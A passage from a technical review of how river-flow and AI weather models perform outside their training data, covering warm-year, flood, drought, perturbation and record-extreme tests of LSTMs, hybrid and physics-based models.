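HBV's low scores also understate what process-based models can achieve. Xia built one using AI agents that tested refinements to a simple water-conserving model. It has 35 parameters per catchment and doesn't use a neural network to compute daily flow. In held-out years, its median NSE was 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM with the same inputs. On 505 drier Australian catchments that weren't used in its development, it scored 0.778 and the LSTM 0.762. The test years, 2011–2019,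 directly follow the years used for training and model selection, so these results are strong evidence that the model is accurate but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a changed climate.

### Snow

The hybrid's advantage under warming disappears in catchments where more than 30% of precipitation falls as snow. Bohl and colleagues report that in these catchments the LSTM's median NSE fell from 0.82 in the cold period to 0.73 in the five warmest years, the hybrid's from 0.73 to 0.66, and the regional HBV's from 0.60 to 0.47. The losses in KGE did not differ significantly between the models, and the LSTM stayed the most accurate throughout. In rain-fed catchments, the hybrid's NSE fell only from 0.70 to 0.69.

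Flatter spring floods could explain part of the fall in NSE, but the models' errors also grew. HBV and the hybrid simulate snowpack, which hydrologists can check. In Austria and Switzerland, both models underestimated the water stored as snow by 22–24% in the cold period and by 33–37% in the warmest years.

One likely cause is that rain gauges miss some of the snow that blows past them. HBV and the hybrid conserve water, so they can't produce meltwater from snow that the gauge never recorded. An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn to add what is missing. In the warm period, the LSTM underestimated mean flow in these catchments by 7%, compared with 14% for the hybrid and 24% for the regional HBV. Bohl and colleagues also suspect HBV's simple melt formula, which leaves out sunlight and wind. Including a physical process in a model therefore helps only if the equation and its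 inputs are good enough.

### Withholding the largest floods

Hydrologists can also divide a record by the size of its floods, which they describe by return period. A river has a one-in-five chance of exceeding its 5-year flood in any given year. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained models for 498 US catchments only on years without a flood above the 5-year level, then tested them on years with one. They compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that must conserve water, the process-based Sacramento model and the US government's National Water Model.

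In the withheld flood years, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.81, the water-conserving LSTM 0.77, the National Water Model 0.67 and the Sacramento model 0.66. Frame and colleagues concluded that the common worry that data-driven models become unreliable in extreme events was "incorrect". They were surprised that the water-conserving version did worse than the ordinary LSTM, since they had expected the constraint to help when more rain fell than in training.

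The LSTM's 0.81 is higher than the 0.71 it scored in a conventional test on 1996–2014, although unfamiliar floods should be harder to predict. Flow varies more in flood years, which enlarges NSE's denominator and so raises the score. The error in the highest 2% of flows is a more direct measure. The LSTM underestimated these flows by 7% in the conventional test and 17% in the withheld one, less than the Sacramento model's 16% and 31%. The test years differ, so the comparison is rough, but both models seem to have got worse at predicting the highest flows.

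The National Water Model did slightly better than the LSTM on floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, but it had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on a continuous period without leaving out the extreme events.

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues repeated the test with the hybrid in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025). They trained on 9,489 catchment-years from 531 US catchments and tested on 3,429, leaving a one-year gap between training and test data so that weather from a test year could not leak into training. Over all test days, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

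They then sorted 17,580 flood peaks by return period. The LSTM was slightly better than the hybrid up to the 25-year flood. Beyond that, the two were about equal, and they differed less than copies of the same model trained with different random seeds. For the rarest floods, typical errors approached 60% for every model, including HBV. The LSTM cannot predict flows above a certain maximum, however much rain falls. HBV and the hybrid have no such limit, but they lack a fast route for water to reach the river, so they can spread a sudden flood over too many days.

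Frame and colleagues and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues drew different lessons partly because they asked different questions. Frame and colleagues tested whether an LSTM loses more accuracy than older models when floods exceed the training data, and found that on the whole it did not. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested whether adding process equations helps, and found no strong evidence either way. Neither result shows that an LSTM is safe to use for predicting a 100-year flood, because even the best available model can miss more than half the water.

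A third group is more optimistic about hybrids. During the public review of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' paper, the hydrologist Chaopeng Shen objected that his group's hybrid had beaten the LSTM in nearly every flood class. He attributed the discrepancy to differences in software and to the comparison of five averaged LSTMs with one hybrid. He also argued that scattering test years among training years made the task too easy, and preferred to test on a separate, continuous period. Acuña Espinoza's team defended its implementation and experiments as appropriate in *Response to CC1*.

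*Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (Song, Sawadekar, Shen and colleagues, 2026) later reported that an improved hybrid beat the LSTM on floods above the 5-year level. For floods with return periods of 50 years or more, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.06 higher and its peak errors were smaller in 80% of cases. The choice of training objective affected the hybrid more than the LSTM. This suggests that the two groups may both be right about the models they built, and that hybrids vary too much for one conclusion to cover them all.

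All of these tests set the 5-year threshold separately for each river, which favours the networks. A 50-year flood in a dry catchment can be smaller, per unit of area, than an ordinary winter flow in a wet one, so a network trained on hundreds of catchments may have had flows of that size in its training data. HBV and the Sacramento model were tuned one river at a time and did not have this advantage. The advantage is useful, but it does not extend to a flood larger than any in the whole collection.

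### When the catchment itself changes

Dry periods are difficult for most river models. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark, trained models on data up to 2010 and tested them on 2011–2022. Every model did worse in dry years than in wet ones. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, had the largest gap, with an NSE of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones. Some of that gap may again come from the NSE's denominator, since flow varies less in a dry year.

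Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, propose comparing models with a benchmark that changes over time instead of one long-term average. Models trained with the new score reproduced both wet and dry years better. However, a long drought can also change how a catchment responds to rain, and a better score can't remove that difficulty.

The best-known example is Australia's Millennium Drought, which affected the country's south-east from about 1997 to 2009. Margarita Saft and her colleagues reported in 2015 that many catchments produced less flow during long droughts than they had from the same annual rainfall before. They found a significant change in a little under half of the cases they examined, more often in dry, flat catchments with little forest. In 2021 Tim Peterson and his colleagues reported that more than a third of the catchments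 they studied had not recovered seven years after the drought ended. They thought the most likely explanation was that plants were using a larger share of the rain.

For a model that receives only recent weather, this is a conditional shift, because the same inputs now lead to less flow. Process-based models had trouble with it too. Those tuned to wetter years tended to predict too much flow during the drought. One possible reason is that stores like HBV's can't carry a ten-year deficit if they refill after a wet season or two. An LSTM that receives only the past 365 days of weather, like the one Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained, has no direct information about the nine years before that.

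A model can fail in a drier climate because of how it was tuned, even if its equations are adequate. Hydrologists later tested five process-based models in 86 Australian catchments, searching for parameters that worked in both wet and dry periods. Such parameters often existed even where a model had failed the differential split-sample test, but the usual tuning on wet years had selected others. This is another example of underspecification, because the wet record could not distinguish the parameters that would work in a drought from those that would not. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the model and its tuning method together, and better tuning might fix the problem. However, the hydrologists needed data from the dry years to find the robust parameters.

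### How far a record can reach

Tests on real records have the advantage that gauges measured how the rivers responded to warming, so nobody has to assume it. But even the warmest years in the Alpine test were only about 2 °C above the training period, half the +4 °C that other researchers impose in simulated tests. A 2 °C change is also small compared with the difference between winter and summer, so most days in the test were probably no warmer than some day in training. The test therefore mainly covers new combinations of familiar weather.

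Years used to train a model can't also serve as an independent test of it. In the review of the flood study, Eduardo Acuna pointed out that nobody building an operational model would leave out any years, least of all those with extreme events. Someone who wants the best forecast for the 2050s should likewise train on both warm and cold years. The final model will then differ from the one that passed the test, and there will be no warmer record to check it against.

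## Changing the weather fed to river models

A perturbation test examines how a trained model behaves in weather that no gauge has recorded. A hydrologist runs the model on past weather, then runs it again with one thing changed, such as 4 °C added to every day's temperature. There are no observations to compare with the second run, so the hydrologist uses physical reasoning to judge how the two runs differ. For example, if the same rain falls on a warmer catchment, more of it should evaporate and less should reach the river.

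Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when nobody knows a program's correct output but they do know how the outputs of two runs should be related. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied it to learned and process-based river models. The paper found that the learned models were more accurate on past records, but that the size and even the sign of a simulated response could depend on the training data.

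The method suits climate projections because it can be applied to the final model, trained on every available year, and because the imposed change can be larger than any in the record. Its weakness is that the expected answer comes from theory.

### Adding warmth but no rain

Wi and Steinschneider first ran this kind of test in California, where they added up to 4 °C to the recorded temperatures of 15 catchments and left precipitation unchanged. Their LSTM was more accurate on past flows than three process-based models, with an average NSE of 0.86 against 0.79 for the best of them. But as the temperature rose, the LSTM's simulated annual flow increased in 6 catchments, while the process-based models simulated a decline in all 15.

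A test on held-out years from the same rivers had shown little sign of this. When the two hydrologists trained the LSTM on the 15 coldest years and tested it on the 10 warmest, its average NSE was still 0.79. In real warm years, rain and sunlight differ too, and the temperature is probably much less than 4 °C above that of cold years.

A model can also get the direction right and still predict far too much drying. Wi and Steinschneider therefore designed a second experiment, on 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, to test the size of the response. It relies on two formulas for potential evaporation, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never ran dry. Hamon's formula uses only day length L and temperature T:

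$$E_{\mathrm{H}} \propto L\,\frac{e_s(T)}{T+273.2}$$

where e_s is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available at the surface, the net radiation R_n:

$$E_{\mathrm{PT}} \propto \frac{\Delta(T)}{\Delta(T)+\gamma}\,R_n$$

Here Δ is the slope of e_s against temperature and γ is nearly constant.

On a 10 °C day, 4 °C of warming raises Hamon's estimate by about 28%. In the Priestley–Taylor formula, temperature acts mainly through the fraction, which grows by only about 10%, while net radiation barely changes. Before the warming, the two formulas give very similar values, so past flows can't show which one a model should follow, as in the two-input example.

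Wi and Steinschneider trained each model twice, once with each estimate as an input. They then raised the temperature by 4 °C, recalculated potential evaporation and left the rest of the weather unchanged. The table gives the median change in average flow, or a description of the change where they report no number.

| Model | Hamon (temperature) | Priestley–Taylor (energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Three process-based models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
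| LSTM | within the same range | −20% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | smaller loss than the process-based models | larger loss than the process-based models |
| Mass-conserving LSTM with an evaporation limit | close to the process-based models | close to the process-based models |

The LSTM predicted about a fifth less flow whichever evaporation estimate it received. It seems to have relied on temperature, which was also an input. A good model could also ignore the estimate and work out evaporation from temperature and sunlight, but it would predict the smaller loss in both cases, while the LSTM predicted the larger one. The LSTM's prediction is an error only if the energy-based estimate is closer to the truth.

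The LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States predicted a median flow loss of 25% for the 29 in the Great Lakes basin. Its inputs include temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure, but no estimate of evaporation. To find out why the predicted loss was so large, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of US catchments with nearly equal precipitation. A catchment 4 °C warmer than its partner had about 20% less flow on average, close to what the LSTM predicted for 4 °C of warming. But the warmer catchment also received about 9% more sunlight, and its potential evaporation was about 20% higher. They estimate that with sunlight held fixed, 4 °C of warming would raise potential evaporation by only about 11.5% in the median catchment. The LSTM may have correctly learned how warm and cool places differ, then applied that difference to warming that brings no extra sunlight.

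Training on more places did help in other ways. Warming should make snow melt earlier in the year, and the national LSTM's shift in timing was closer to the process-based models' shift than any regional network's was. The national LSTM was also more stable when Wi and Steinschneider updated the fixed descriptors of each catchment, such as its average temperature, to match the warmer weather. The same update made the Great Lakes networks simulate an increase in flow in 15% to 40% of catchments, depending on the network and the evaporation formula.

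### Why conserving water was not enough

The mass-conserving LSTM accounts for all the rain it receives. Each day it divides the new rain among its cells in fractions that add up to one, moves water between cells, and releases some from each. River flow is the total released from all cells except one, called the trash cell. Water released from the trash cell represents evaporation and any other loss from the catchment that doesn't reach the river.

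Over many years the amount in storage changes little, so average flow Q is roughly precipitation P minus losses L:

$$Q \approx P - L$$

This equation holds for any loss between zero and P. For example, a catchment that receives 1,000 mm of rain a year and loses 600 mm has 400 mm of flow. If warming raises the loss to 630 mm, flow falls by 7.5%, and if it raises the loss to 680 mm, flow falls by 20%. Both results conserve water, so the equation does not stop a network from continuing to tie losses to temperature if it has learned to.

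Wi and Steinschneider's fix was to limit what the trash cell can remove. If its release h_D on some day exceeds potential evaporation E, the excess goes back to the river:

$$Q = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_d + \max(0,\; h_D - E)$$

They checked the trash cells against satellite-based estimates of actual evaporation, which no model had used in training. Without the limit, the median KGE was between 0.53 and 0.57, and on some days the trash cell removed two to five times the estimated evaporation. With the limit, the trash cells matched the estimates about as well as the best process-based models, whose median KGE was 0.79 to 0.80.

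This success depends on the evaporation estimate the modeller supplies. If it comes from Hamon's formula, the limited network simulates the larger loss, just as the process-based models do. The limit also assumes that water leaves only by evaporation or the river, so it would not suit a catchment that loses much water to irrigation or deep groundwater. Wi and Steinschneider consider the assumption reasonable for the Great Lakes.

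Physical constraints can also reduce accuracy, because a network that must conserve water can't make up for rain or snow that the gauges missed. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* reports that enforcing the water balance appears to harm a model's overall skill. Around the Great Lakes, the loss was small. In unfamiliar catchments and later years, the median NSE was 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.65 for the mass-conserving one and 0.66 for the one with the evaporation limit. The process-based models, using parameters taken from nearby catchments, scored 0.50 or less. For projecting average flow in a warmer climate, the 0.02 loss with the evaporation limit seems worth accepting for a more plausible response.

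### Design storms and a ceiling on flow

Engineers size dams and bridges for storms that may not appear in the record, using statistical estimates such as the rainfall expected once in 300 years. Baste and colleagues fed storms of this kind to an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. They chose 201 very wet days in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded rain with one-day, three-day and five-day storms of increasing rarity. For comparison, they also ran a hybrid of an LSTM and HBV.

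In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year one-day storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm. The hybrid's peak flow rose by 51% and the LSTM's by only 6%. As a storm grows, more of the ground becomes saturated, so the share of rain that reaches the river should usually rise or at least hold steady, but in the LSTM it fell. The highest flow the LSTM simulated in any design storm was 60 mm a day, from a storm of 304 mm. Its simulated flow did not exceed that even when it was given an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

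Part of the explanation is a limit built into the LSTM, which Baste and colleagues credit to earlier work by the hydrologist Frederik Kratzert and his co-authors. Each memory cell j passes on a hidden value

$$h_j = o_j \tanh(c_j)$$

where c_j is the cell's content and o_j is the output gate, a number between 0 and 1. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so h_j also lies between −1 and 1. The last layer multiplies each hidden value by a fixed weight w_j and adds a constant b, called the bias. Since w_j h_j can't exceed |w_j|,

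$$\hat{Q} = b + \sum_j w_j h_j \;\le\; b + \sum_j |w_j|$$

Rainfall does not appear on the right-hand side. Once training has fixed the weights, no storm can push the predicted flow above this ceiling.

The Swiss LSTM's ceiling was 73 mm a day, but the largest flood in its training data was 183 mm a day, so the model could not reproduce some of the floods it had trained on. The design allowed larger weights, which would have raised the ceiling. But flow exceeded 73 mm a day on only 66 days in the record, about 0.01% of the data, and fitting those days might have made the model worse on ordinary ones. Noisy measurements and the squared-error objective may also have contributed, and Baste and colleagues could not tell which cause mattered most. The ceiling is therefore only partly a failure to extrapolate, because the model also failed to learn rare events in its training data.

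The model stopped at 60 instead of reaching its ceiling of 73 because that would require every hidden value to be at the right extreme at once. Suppose a model has two cells, with weights of 30 and −20 and a bias of 5. Its prediction reaches the ceiling of 55 only if the first hidden value is 1 and the second is −1. If heavy rain pushes both towards 1, the prediction approaches 15.

Baste and colleagues found that only about 40% to 75% of the cells were saturated in the one-day storms, fewer than they had expected. They counted a cell as saturated when tanh(c) was beyond ±0.9, close to its limit of ±1. The share barely changed as the storms grew. One reason is that the amount a cell adds in a day, i × g, is always below 1, because the input gate i lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate content g between −1 and 1. A cell that starts at zero therefore ends the day below 1, where tanh is at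 most 0.76. In the three-day storms, the cells could accumulate more, and many more of them saturated.

The gates can also block new rain. Suppose a cell's input gate depends on the day's rainfall r, in millimetres, as i = σ(2 − 0.05r), where σ is the S-shaped function that keeps gates between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.73 with 20 mm of rain, 0.05 with 100 mm, and practically zero with 300 mm, so less of a larger storm enters the cell. Baste and colleagues found that most of the one-day design storms never reached the cells' memory, because the input gate filtered them out or the forget gate f discarded most of what the cells already held.

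Enlarging the network from 64 to 256 cells raised the ceiling to 120 mm a day and the highest simulated flow to 75. Adding 531 US catchments to the training data raised these to 194 and 110, but the US data contained a flood of 299 mm a day, so the model still could not reach the top of its training range. Giving extra weight to the largest errors in training raised the 64-cell network's ceiling to about 101 without a matching rise in the simulated floods, and its median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

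The hybrid has no such ceiling, and its flow grew roughly in proportion to the rain because its groundwater stores drain in proportion to what they hold. That is more plausible than a plateau, but the simulated flow may still be too low if a saturated catchment sends a growing share of the rain to the river. The hybrid's highest simulated flow was 144 mm a day, also less than the largest flood in the record.

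### Many small experiments on one model

Li and colleagues turned perturbation testing into a benchmark, HydroTuring, with 37 pass-or-fail experiments called probes. Most of them use generated weather on an invented catchment, and about half compare two or more runs that differ in one respect. As a check on the probes themselves, each one must pass models that obey the relevant law exactly and fail models that the benchmark's contributors broke on purpose. One of the broken models, which caps flow at 25 mm a day, passed the extreme-rain probe with 4 of 10 random weather sequences, which is a good reason to run every probe several times.

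One of the models tested was a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM. It outputs only flow, so it could be scored on just 11 probes, and it failed 6 of them.

- Li and colleagues multiplied the largest storm by up to ten. Of 526 mm of added rain, the LSTM sent 35 mm to the river, although the soil could hold only 320 mm in total. An exact model sent between 56% and 100% of the added rain.
- During two years without rain, the flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day instead of dwindling.
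- After an added storm of 120 mm, flow on a later day was 0.18 mm lower than it would have been without the storm.
- When snow fell as rain instead, total flow changed by 8.4% of that precipitation, against a permitted 5%.
- Hourly and daily versions of the same weather gave flow totals that differed by 74% of the precipitation.
- Under warming and cooling of 3 °C, flow moved in the right direction every time, but too little. It changed by 0.088 mm for each millimetre of change in potential evaporation. The pass mark was 0.10, and an exact model gave 0.20.

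Some of these failures are more serious than others. The pass marks are conventions, and 0.088 is close to 0.10. Sending only 7% of the added rain to the river is a much larger error, because the minimum plausible share is several times higher. This error resembles the plateau in the Swiss LSTM.

The weak response to warming is the opposite of what Wi and Steinschneider found, but both results can be right because the models, catchments and inputs all differed. Li and colleagues also kept the LSTM's catchment descriptors fixed, and its response grew stronger when they updated them to match the warmer weather. Because the two results conflict, a hydrologist can't assume that LSTMs exaggerate drying and simply correct for it.

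Process-based models did about as well as learned ones, passing 76% of their scored probes against 74%. Including physical equations in a model evidently does not guarantee that the whole model behaves physically. Five of the learned models were versions of a mass-conserving network saved at different stages of training. All five balanced their water to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed between two and six other probes. A hybrid with HBV at its core failed six probes, and in one run it produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain.

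### Where the expected answer comes from

The tests in California relied on the assumption that annual flow should fall if temperature rises and precipitation stays the same. Warming might instead leave more water for the river, because it moves runoff from summer, when evaporation is strong, to winter, when it is weak. Wi and Steinschneider considered this objection and rejected it, mainly because studies of real rivers in the United States have linked warming to lower flow for a given amount of precipitation. They also found that the national LSTM increased flow in some places with little or no snow, where this shift in runoff can't explain the increase.

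Glaciers are an exception, because a warming glacier can release extra water for some decades. The national LSTM predicted higher flow in 27 of its 531 catchments, and 17 of these contained some permanent snow or ice. In some of those 17, the LSTM's prediction may have been correct even though the test counted it as an error.

The expected size of a response is less certain than its direction. On California's Feather River, three process-based models all reproduced past flows well but simulated losses of 26, 16 and 18 mm of annual flow per degree of warming. Around the Great Lakes, process-based models differed even on whether low flows would rise or fall, so they provide no standard for judging a neural network there. Wi and Steinschneider's main result is better supported because it relies on physical evidence that temperature-based formulas overstate future evaporation. The process-based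 models only convert that difference in evaporation into a difference in flow.

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, argue that the traditional process-based models, rather than the LSTMs, may respond wrongly to a changed climate. They tested four process-based models and two LSTMs on 148 catchments in north-eastern North America. One LSTM was trained on those catchments, and the other on a further 1,000 as well, many of them in warmer places. In the test years, the LSTM trained on more catchments had a median NSE of 0.76, against 0.63 for the best process-based model.

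Martel and colleagues' best evidence concerns rain. When they added 20% to precipitation, flow in the larger LSTM rose by 31.1%, or about 1.55% for each 1% of added rain. The three most accurate process-based models gave typical values of 1.65 to 1.77. Three quarters of the published estimates for 20 catchments in the region are below 1.5, compared with 37% of the larger LSTM's values, 48% of the smaller one's, and only 7% to 23% for the three process-based models. Twenty catchments is a small sample and such estimates vary with the method, but they come from records of real rivers, so they don't depend on any of the tested models being right.

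Martel and colleagues also looked for places that already have the climate projected for each catchment. They compared the flow measured at the ten closest matches with each model's simulation of the future. The larger LSTM came closest on average. This comparison favours it because the matching places came from the 1,000 extra catchments it had trained on, but that can't fully explain the results, since the smaller LSTM came second without training on them. A more basic problem is that the match used temperature, precipitation and catchment area but not sunlight. If the warmer places were also sunnier, a model that didn't separate the effects of temperature and sunlight would do well on this test and still exaggerate the drying caused by warming alone.

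The two studies conflict less on temperature than they seem to. All four of Martel and colleagues' process-based models estimate evaporation with temperature-based formulas, which Wi and Steinschneider would expect to exaggerate drying. The larger LSTM predicted a smaller loss of annual flow under warming than these four models did, and the smaller LSTM predicted a larger one. Neither result shows whether an LSTM would match an energy-based estimate, and neither network received sunlight as an input.

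Reichert and colleagues found that models could pass the same perturbation tests and still give different quantitative answers. Testing the direction of a model's response can rule out a bad model, but a reservoir planner can't use that test to determine how much water to expect.

### What breaks when one input changes alone

Weather variables depend on each other, so changing only one can create weather that would never occur. In the Great Lakes experiment, Wi and Steinschneider added 4 °C but left the amount of moisture in the air as recorded. Warming air from 10 °C to 14 °C without adding vapour lowers its relative humidity from 80% to about 61%. Drier air takes up more water, so part of the large water loss predicted by the LSTM could be reasonable for such unusual weather. The dryness could have little effect on the process-based models' predictions, because the energy-based formula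 takes little account of it.

This can't explain the national LSTM's result, because Wi and Steinschneider raised its vapour pressure input along with the temperature and its predicted flow still fell by 25%. Its failure is therefore perhaps the more convincing of the two, although its different inputs and weather data complicate the comparison with the other models.

A perturbation test deliberately breaks some of the correlations that a neural network learned from its training data. A strange response may therefore mean that the network learned the wrong relation, or only that it was not trained on this combination of inputs. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge this ambiguity, as do Li and colleagues for their invented catchment. Baste and colleagues reduced the problem by adding their design storms only on days that were already very wet, so that the temperature and sunshine would roughly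 suit heavy rain.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* that an expected relation between two runs of a learned substitute for a physical simulation is not automatically valid, and that its preconditions help determine whether a violation is meaningful. For the warming test, one precondition would be that the catchment has no significant glacier.

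The alternative is to use complete weather simulated by climate models, in which temperature, rain and humidity change together. When Martel and colleagues did this with 22 climate models, the LSTMs and the process-based models projected similar changes in annual flow, but the LSTMs projected much larger declines in autumn and smaller ones in the other seasons. These inputs are more realistic, but so many things change at once that physical reasoning no longer gives a clear expected answer. Correcting the climate models' biases can also disturb the relations between variables, although Martel and colleagues used a method designed to correct several variables jointly.

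Someone deciding whether to use a model may care less about why it failed than about whether it will receive similar inputs in use. The flood-forecasting LSTM's trouble with hourly data is harmless if it only receives daily data. Climate projections show temperature rising without a matching rise in sunlight, so a wrong response to that combination is a problem whether or not it appeared in the network's training data. Engineers might also plan for the Swiss storm of 304 mm in a day, and a dam designer who relied on the LSTM would prepare for a flow of 60 mm a day on rivers where the training record already contains a flow of 183 mm a day.

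## Weather and climate models tested on data outside their training

A learned weather model is trained on data up to some date and then used to forecast later weather. Each forecast is a small test of how well the model works in a climate warmer than the one it was trained on, and observations show within days how accurate the forecast was. Researchers can also make the test harder by choosing record-breaking weather or by removing some kinds of weather from the training data.

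### Forecasts that resemble an earlier climate

Landsberg and Barnes tested FourCastNet, trained on data from 1979–2015, and Pangu-Weather, trained on data from 1979–2017. They compared forecasts for five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025, with ERA5 over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The table gives the average temperature error in kelvin (a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C). Negative values mean the forecasts were too cold.

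| Model | 2 days ahead | 9 days ahead | Coldest tenth, 9 days ahead | Hottest tenth, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 | −0.45 | about 0 | −0.91 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 | −0.07 | +0.12 | −0.34 |

To express the bias in years, Landsberg and Barnes looked for the five-year span of ERA5 that best matched each forecast climate. The forecasts lagged by 15 to 20 years, and by 20 to 25 years in the eastern United States. Repeating the weather from nine days earlier gave almost exactly the right climate, so the models started from up-to-date information and drifted away from it. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the hottest forecasts were worst because the training data contain too little modern heat. Those data contain two to three times as many examples cold enough to rank in the coldest tenth of recent temperatures as examples hot enough to rank in the hottest tenth.

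It is uncertain whether Pangu-Weather's bias comes from a pull towards an older climate. The bias shrank between the two-day and nine-day forecasts, whereas a steady pull should make it grow. At 0.07 K, it also seems too small to represent 15 years of warming over land. Both models started from the US weather service's analyses of the atmosphere but had trained on ERA5, so an offset between the two datasets could account for part of the error.

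An earlier test supports the idea that forecasts are pulled towards the training climate. According to Landsberg and Barnes, Thomas Rackow and his colleagues ran three learned models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS, in the climates of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The forecasts were generally too warm in 1955, slightly too cold in 2023 and much too cold in 2049. A fixed fault in the models or the data would not make forecasts too warm in one climate and too cold in another.

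The climate emulator ACE2 had the same problem, even though it receives the carbon dioxide level as an input. Its developers trained it on 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. Landsberg and Barnes ran it five times from 1940 and examined 1996–2010, which had been left out of training. Its winter land temperatures in those years were 0.35 K too cold on average, even though it had trained on the warmer years that followed and so did not have to extrapolate to unseen warmth. The bias was largest where winters had warmed most. It was also worse for the coldest temperatures than for the hottest, the opposite of the weather models. Cold extremes have warmed faster than hot ones over much of the Northern Hemisphere since 1940, so this pattern is also consistent with a model that does not fully reproduce the warming.

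### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind over land went beyond its 1979–2017 range for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. They then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

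Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and the more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

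The growing underestimate is weaker evidence for a cap than it appears. Suppose the temperature on some future day, measured relative to normal, is

$$Y = m + e$$

where m is the part that today's weather determines and e is unpredictable. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast m, the average of the possible outcomes. If m and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances s² and t², then the average forecast on days when the temperature turns out to be y is

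$$E[m \mid Y=y] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,y$$

With s = 4 and t = 2, the fraction is 0.8. On days that turn out 10 °C above normal, the average forecast is 8 °C above normal, which is 2 °C too low. On days 15 °C above normal, it is 3 °C too low. The underestimate grows in proportion to the extreme, even though the forecast has the lowest possible squared error and no upper limit.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that Zhang and colleagues selected test cases by their outcome. This problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, affects any such test. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and added tests that also count false alarms. In those tests, HRES still did better than the learned models.

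The selection effect can't by itself explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation, so it should produce a realistic number of extremes, whereas a forecast of the average smooths many of them away. Even so, a perfect single simulation would underestimate record days by as much as a forecast of the average does, and its errors would be more scattered. If its forecast is m + e′, where e′ is independent of e and equally variable, it also averages 8 °C on days that turn out 10 °C above normal.

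Something else must have helped HRES. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes most of the difference in rankings to miscalibration, which means forecasting extremes too often or too rarely. HRES forecasts records much more often than the learned models do, which is an advantage in a test that penalises misses more than false alarms. The reference data can also affect the rankings. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking of models for 2020. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses. When they repeated the comparison with one reference, they used HRES's for all the models.

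*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tries to remove the effect of calibration by converting every model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical procedure. After this conversion, GraphCast's and FuXi's forecasts were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. Because the procedure is fitted with hindsight, it measures the information in a forecast, which may be more than a user could extract at the time. Someone who relies on GraphCast's raw temperature forecasts will still miss many records.

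Smoothing may also explain the pattern in Landsberg and Barnes's table, because it makes the hottest forecasts too cool and the coldest too warm. For FourCastNet at nine days, the midpoint between the errors in the two tails is about −0.45 K, the same as its average bias. A uniform cold bias plus ordinary smoothing would produce these numbers even if the model had no special difficulty with modern heat.

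### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of possible forecasts instead of one average, which avoids part of the difficulty of forecasting record-breaking weather. For example, if the record is 40 °C and the forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 39 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the average is below the record but the ensemble still gives a 16% chance of breaking it.

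In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for 2022 from two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record fell, 0 if not). For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

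Wessel and colleagues defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum. But according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so some of these records may have been no hotter than days in its training data.

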